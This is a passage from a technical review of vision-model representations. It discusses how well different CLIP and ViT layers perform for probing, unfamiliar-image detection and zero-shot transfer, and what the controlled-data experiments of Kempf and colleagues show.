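But sensitivity can also rise because the training images move closer together. In the example, if a later layer reduces the distance among training images from 10 to 5 and leaves the other distance at 12, sensitivity rises from 0.2 to 1.4. A network that had memorised its few training images of blond men could produce this pattern. Uselis and Oh mention such memorisation as a possible reason for the last layer's weakness. This memorisation would result from training on rare groups and need not involve a general change from one kind of concept to another.

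### Detecting unfamiliar images

The last layer is usually the best single layer for detecting images that belong to none of the known classes. *Mysteries of the Deep* (Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues, 2025) tested seven kinds of encoder, including CLIP, DINOv2, SigLIP 2 and a small Perception Encoder. With CLIP, the method turns an image's similarities to the class texts into probabilities and flags the image as unfamiliar if the highest one is below a threshold. For middle layers, the researchers reused the model's final normalisation and projection.

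Detection generally improved with depth, with a few exceptions that depended on the model. Like the logit lens, this comparison may underestimate the middle layers. But it shows that the information a probe can use may peak at a different depth from the information CLIP's text matching can use.

Averaging the scores of several layers worked better in some models. To choose the layers, Meza De la Jara and colleagues tried different combinations on unlabelled images of familiar classes and kept the one whose scores were most concentrated. With ImageNet as the familiar dataset, they measured the share of unfamiliar images that the method wrongly accepted when it accepted 95% of the familiar ones. In a CLIP encoder with 32 × 32-pixel patches, this error fell from 45.6% to 29.0%. With 16 × 16-pixel patches, it fell from 42.3% to 30.7% on average across four sets of unfamiliar images, but rose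 from 37.4% to 45.6% on one of them.

Combining layers hardly helped the label-trained ViTs. In a larger CLIP encoder and the small Perception Encoder, adding too many layers made detection worse. Middle layers can therefore contribute useful information even when they alone are no better than the last layer.

### Distribution shift and weak final layers

Odonnat, Feofanov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Layer by layer, module by module* that distribution shift is the main cause of weak final layers. They trained linear probes on every layer of an 86-million-parameter ViT that had been trained on labelled images, using 11 datasets that included flowers, pets, sketches and corrupted CIFAR-10 images. On some datasets, accuracy peaked before the last layer and then declined. When they fine-tuned the ViT on each dataset and probed it again, the last layer gave the best accuracy.

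They had no direct measure of how far each dataset was from the original training data, so they inferred it from accuracy after fine-tuning, counting lower accuracy as a larger shift. But accuracy can also be low because a dataset is difficult. Speckle noise, for example, hides details, so it would lower accuracy even in a network trained from the start on speckled images.

Fine-tuning both adapts the model to the images and trains its last layer to separate the same classes that the probe will test. The second effect alone could make the last layer perform best on the probe. Fine-tuning on the same images with an unrelated task, such as detecting whether a picture has been mirrored, could separate the two effects.

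*Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues, 2026) is a larger follow-up that covers 15 vision models and 18 datasets. The models are label-trained ViTs, DINOv2, DINOv3 and AIMv2, and they range from 22 million to 7 billion parameters. None are CLIP encoders. At each layer, the researchers probed the residual stream and seven other places inside the block. Probes most often performed best in the final layer, usually on the hidden units of the MLP.

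Always probing those units in the final layer recovered 42% of the possible gain over the final residual stream, while choosing the best layer of the residual stream for each dataset recovered only 32%. On average, probing a different part of the last block helped more than moving to an earlier layer, so some of the apparent weakness of final layers comes from which part of the layer researchers probe.

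The possible gain tended to be larger on datasets where the models did worse, with a rank correlation of 0.87. This is partly because a probe that is already 99% accurate can improve by only one point. In the 307-million-parameter label-trained ViT, the best location added 1.9 points on satellite images and 7.3 on sketches. But it removed a larger share of the errors on the satellite images, the easier dataset (54%, compared with 13% on the sketches).

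A test with corrupted images gives better evidence about distribution shift. Classifiers trained on clean CIFAR-10 images were tested on increasingly corrupted versions. As the corruption increased, the best results came from progressively earlier layers. Limited room for improvement cannot explain this change, so distribution shift probably favours earlier layers in this setting.

### What the stronger claim requires

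These studies compare how useful the layers are. The stronger claim is that the pattern of concept change itself, such as how early objects become readable or how abruptly the layers change, is linked to zero-shot transfer. To support it, researchers would have to show four things:

1. They can measure the pattern reliably.
2. Models with different patterns also differ in zero-shot transfer.
3. Differences in training data, scale and objective do not explain this relationship.
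4. Changing the pattern changes transfer.

Task accuracy across layers does not measure concept change, because a layer can become less useful for one task while still representing the same concepts. The accuracy curve also depends on the details of the test. In the March 2026 study, probes on the MLP's hidden units worked well in the middle layers under strong shift, but their accuracy plunged in the final layers. In the November follow-up, the same units in the final layer were the best fixed choice overall. The first study used the CLS token of one model, while the second averaged the patch tokens within each of many models.

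More direct measures of concept change also have problems. Phase boundaries vary between measures, and vision studies lack the pseudo-concept control that would show whether a concept's direction turns more than an arbitrary one. A useful first step would be to measure the same pattern in many models with two separate sets of images. If the two sets produced different rankings of the models, the measure could not explain why some models transfer better.

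### Comparing patterns across models

None of the main results above correlates a layer-by-layer measure of concept change with zero-shot accuracy across models. Meza De la Jara and colleagues come closest. They used SVCCA, which measures how well the activation patterns of two layers line up, and found that similarity fell faster with distance between layers in CLIP than in label-trained models. CLIP also gained most from combining layers, and they suggest that its more varied layers provide complementary information.

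This comparison concerns the detection of unfamiliar images, not the classification of familiar ones. Diversity between layers did not fully explain which models benefited. The researchers add that different layers must also make reasonably consistent predictions, which they did in the smaller CLIP encoders but less so in SigLIP 2 and Perception Encoder. An explanation based on two properties can easily be found to fit only seven kinds of model, so it would be more convincing if it predicted the benefit in new models.

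The sample would also have to be much larger. With seven independent models, a correlation must exceed about 0.75 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, compared with about 0.36 with 30 models. Models from one family share data and design, so ten sizes of CLIP would provide less evidence than ten independent models.

Training data and scale are plausible alternative explanations. Odonnat and colleagues found that the advantage of probing somewhere other than the final residual stream shrank with more pretraining. Probing the best location removed 15.7% of errors in the label-trained ViTs but only 7.6% in DINOv3, which had seen the most data. Model size had no significant effect. The researchers note that the families also differ in architecture, objective and data quality, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of scale.

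How often concepts occur in the training data also matters. *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* reports that this frequency predicts how well CLIP handles images with object combinations that were absent from its training data. To help explain transfer, a measure of how concepts change across depth would therefore have to improve predictions that already take frequency into account. Otherwise, it might only reflect that models with better data develop concepts differently and also transfer better.

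### Training CLIP on controlled mixtures

In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) studied the effect of data by training CLIP models from scratch on controlled mixtures of images. They combined a large set of captioned images, mostly photographs, with clipart, infographics, paintings, sketches and "quickdraw" doodles of 345 kinds of object. The main experiments used a ResNet-50 image encoder.

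Each test style had 15 held-out classes, including lions, pizzas and saxophones. The test always used pictures of these classes in that style, and the model had to choose among all 345 class names. When the test style was sketches, for example, the model had to recognise a sketch of a lion after seeing lions only in other styles. The model, training procedure and class distribution stayed the same, and dataset sizes were similar.

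The table shows zero-shot accuracy in per cent. Guessing would give about 0.3%.

| Training images | Clipart | Infographics | Paintings | Quickdraw | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly photographs | 20.3 | 11.8 | 34.1 | 0.8 | 19.5 |
| Photographs and the other styles | 27.4 | 13.6 | 33.8 | 4.8 | 30.1 |
| Photographs and the test style without the 15 classes | 17.1 | 10.8 | 31.4 | 2.0 | 19.2 |
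| All styles, with the 15 classes missing from the test style | 27.6 | 12.7 | 34.6 | 1.7 | 28.1 |
| All styles, with no classes missing | 36.6 | 18.8 | 41.8 | 51.5 | 44.3 |

Adding other styles to the training data improved recognition of sketches by 10.6 points and clipart by 7.1, but did not help with paintings. Because the researchers controlled the training data, these gains are good evidence that a more varied mixture can improve transfer. Classifiers trained on labels also benefited, so the effect does not depend on training with captions.

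Training on sketches of other classes could even hurt accuracy, because a model may learn that every sketch shows one of the classes sketched in its training data. When Kempf and colleagues replaced these training sketches with sketches of objects outside the 345 classes, accuracy on the test sketches rose from 28.1% to 36.9%. Changing the data alone therefore made a large difference to transfer.

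### How Kempf and colleagues measured sharing

Transfer failed most clearly on Quickdraw. The model trained on all styles recognised 50.7% of doodles of classes it had seen as doodles, but only 1.7% of doodles of the 15 missing classes. Half of the captions for the styled images named the style, which might have encouraged the model to keep doodles separate. With neutral captions only, the final vectors of doodles were better aligned with those of other pictures, but accuracy on the missing classes fell to 0.7%, so better alignment at the output was not enough for transfer.

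The researchers then looked for differences inside this second model, using three measures of how much it shares between styles:

- **Representations:** At each layer they examined, they averaged the activations for each class within each style. They then used CKA to test whether the classes had the same relations to one another in two styles. This use of CKA compares two styles at one layer, not two layers.
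- **Neurons:** They estimated how much each neuron affected the score for the correct class and kept the top 10% in each layer. The overlap is the number of neurons that two styles share, divided by the number that appear in either list. If each list has 100 neurons and 40 are in both, the overlap is 40/160 = 0.25.
- **Circuits:** They linked each important neuron to the three earlier neurons with the most influence on it. They then compared the resulting networks of connections for the same class in different styles.

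Quickdraw shared less with the other styles on all three measures. Its average circuit similarity was 0.218, compared with 0.268 for the other styles. Kempf and colleagues conclude that the model processes doodles largely separately. Separate processing works for classes that appeared as doodles in training, but it does not let the model use what it learned about lions from other pictures.

The explanation is plausible, but the evidence comes mainly from one unusual style. Quickdraw images are very simple line drawings, and their appearance alone could cause both low sharing and poor recognition. Infographics had the next-lowest circuit similarity, at 0.246, but nobody has shown how much sharing is enough. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* states in its published abstract that success requires "sufficiently shared representations", but it gives no threshold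 that could predict success in a new style.

Kempf and colleagues did compare how much styles share latents at the output of different models. They trained SAEs on the final vectors of models trained mainly on CC12M, a larger collection of captioned images. For each class, they measured how many of the most important latents two styles had in common. The table combines these results with the models' accuracy. All changes are in percentage points relative to a model without the added styles.

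| Test style | Added training images | Change in shared latents | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipart | Other styles | +7.1 | +6.5 |
| Clipart | Other styles and some clipart | +6.9 | +9.1 |
| Sketches | Other styles | +4.1 | +2.9 |
| Sketches | Other styles and some sketches | +3.4 | +3.4 |

Sharing and accuracy rose in all four comparisons, and both rose more for clipart than for sketches. Within each style, however, the mixture with the larger rise in sharing had the smaller rise in accuracy. These differences are small and may be noise, and four comparisons are too few to establish a close relationship. The comparisons also cover only the final vectors. Comparing the middle layers in the same way across training mixtures would test the researchers' explanation more directly.

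Even a strong correlation between sharing and accuracy would leave the direction of cause uncertain. The researchers changed the training data, which affected both, but did not change sharing in the middle layers while keeping the data fixed. More varied data could improve accuracy in some other way and increase sharing as a side effect.

Sharing representations between styles is also different from changing them across depth. Two models could have the same degree of similarity between photographed and sketched lions at layer 6, even if one model's representations changed gradually from layer to layer and the other's changed abruptly. If sharing does cause better transfer, that would suggest that what the middle layers represent matters, but not that distinct phases or any particular order of concepts matter.

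### Changing the pattern

Work on Perception Encoder shows that zero-shot accuracy and the usefulness of different layers can change separately. Bolya and colleagues started with an ordinary CLIP recipe for a 24-layer encoder and changed it step by step, keeping the training data and compute budget fixed. They measured zero-shot accuracy after each change, then tested how well each version's layers worked for object detection.

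Larger training batches raised accuracy by 0.6 points on ImageNet and by an average of 1.1 points on six related tests. A new optimiser with a higher learning rate added 0.4 and 0.7 points respectively. Neither change improved detection from the best layer. Adding a trained attention step to combine the final tokens changed detection performance across all layers and moved the best layer closer to the output, but it raised accuracy by only 0.3 points on ImageNet and 0.9 on the six tests.

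Zero-shot accuracy can therefore improve even when the middle layers' features do not become better for detection, and the curve of detection performance across layers can change greatly while zero-shot accuracy rises only slightly. This is evidence against a simple link between the curve and zero-shot accuracy. However, detection is only one task, and its curve may miss changes in how the layers represent colours, textures or objects.

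Bolya and colleagues also deliberately changed which layer performed best. They removed the last three layers of the 50-layer encoder, connected layer 47 to a language model, and trained the combined system on 70 million examples. They then attached new language models to different layers of the resulting encoder, and the last layer performed best in every task category. This included locating objects from descriptions, which the additional training did not include. They attribute that improvement to useful features from the middle layers reaching the output.

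This shows that training can change where useful features are most accessible. But it does not isolate the effect of moving the features, because the additional training also trained the encoder on documents, charts and other images, and the tests used newly trained language models instead of CLIP's zero-shot rule.

A more direct experiment would be to train several CLIP models on the same data for the same number of steps. Some would get an extra training term that makes middle-layer activations for the same class more similar across styles. Others would get an equally strong term that makes activations for images of randomly chosen classes more similar. The researcher would leave one style out of the extra term and test zero-shot accuracy on that style. To test the role of concept change across depth, other models would get a term that makes neighbouring layers more or less similar, while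 sharing between styles stays as constant as possible. If accuracy on the held-out style changed with similarity across styles but not with similarity between layers, shared concepts would matter for transfer, but the way they change from layer to layer would not.
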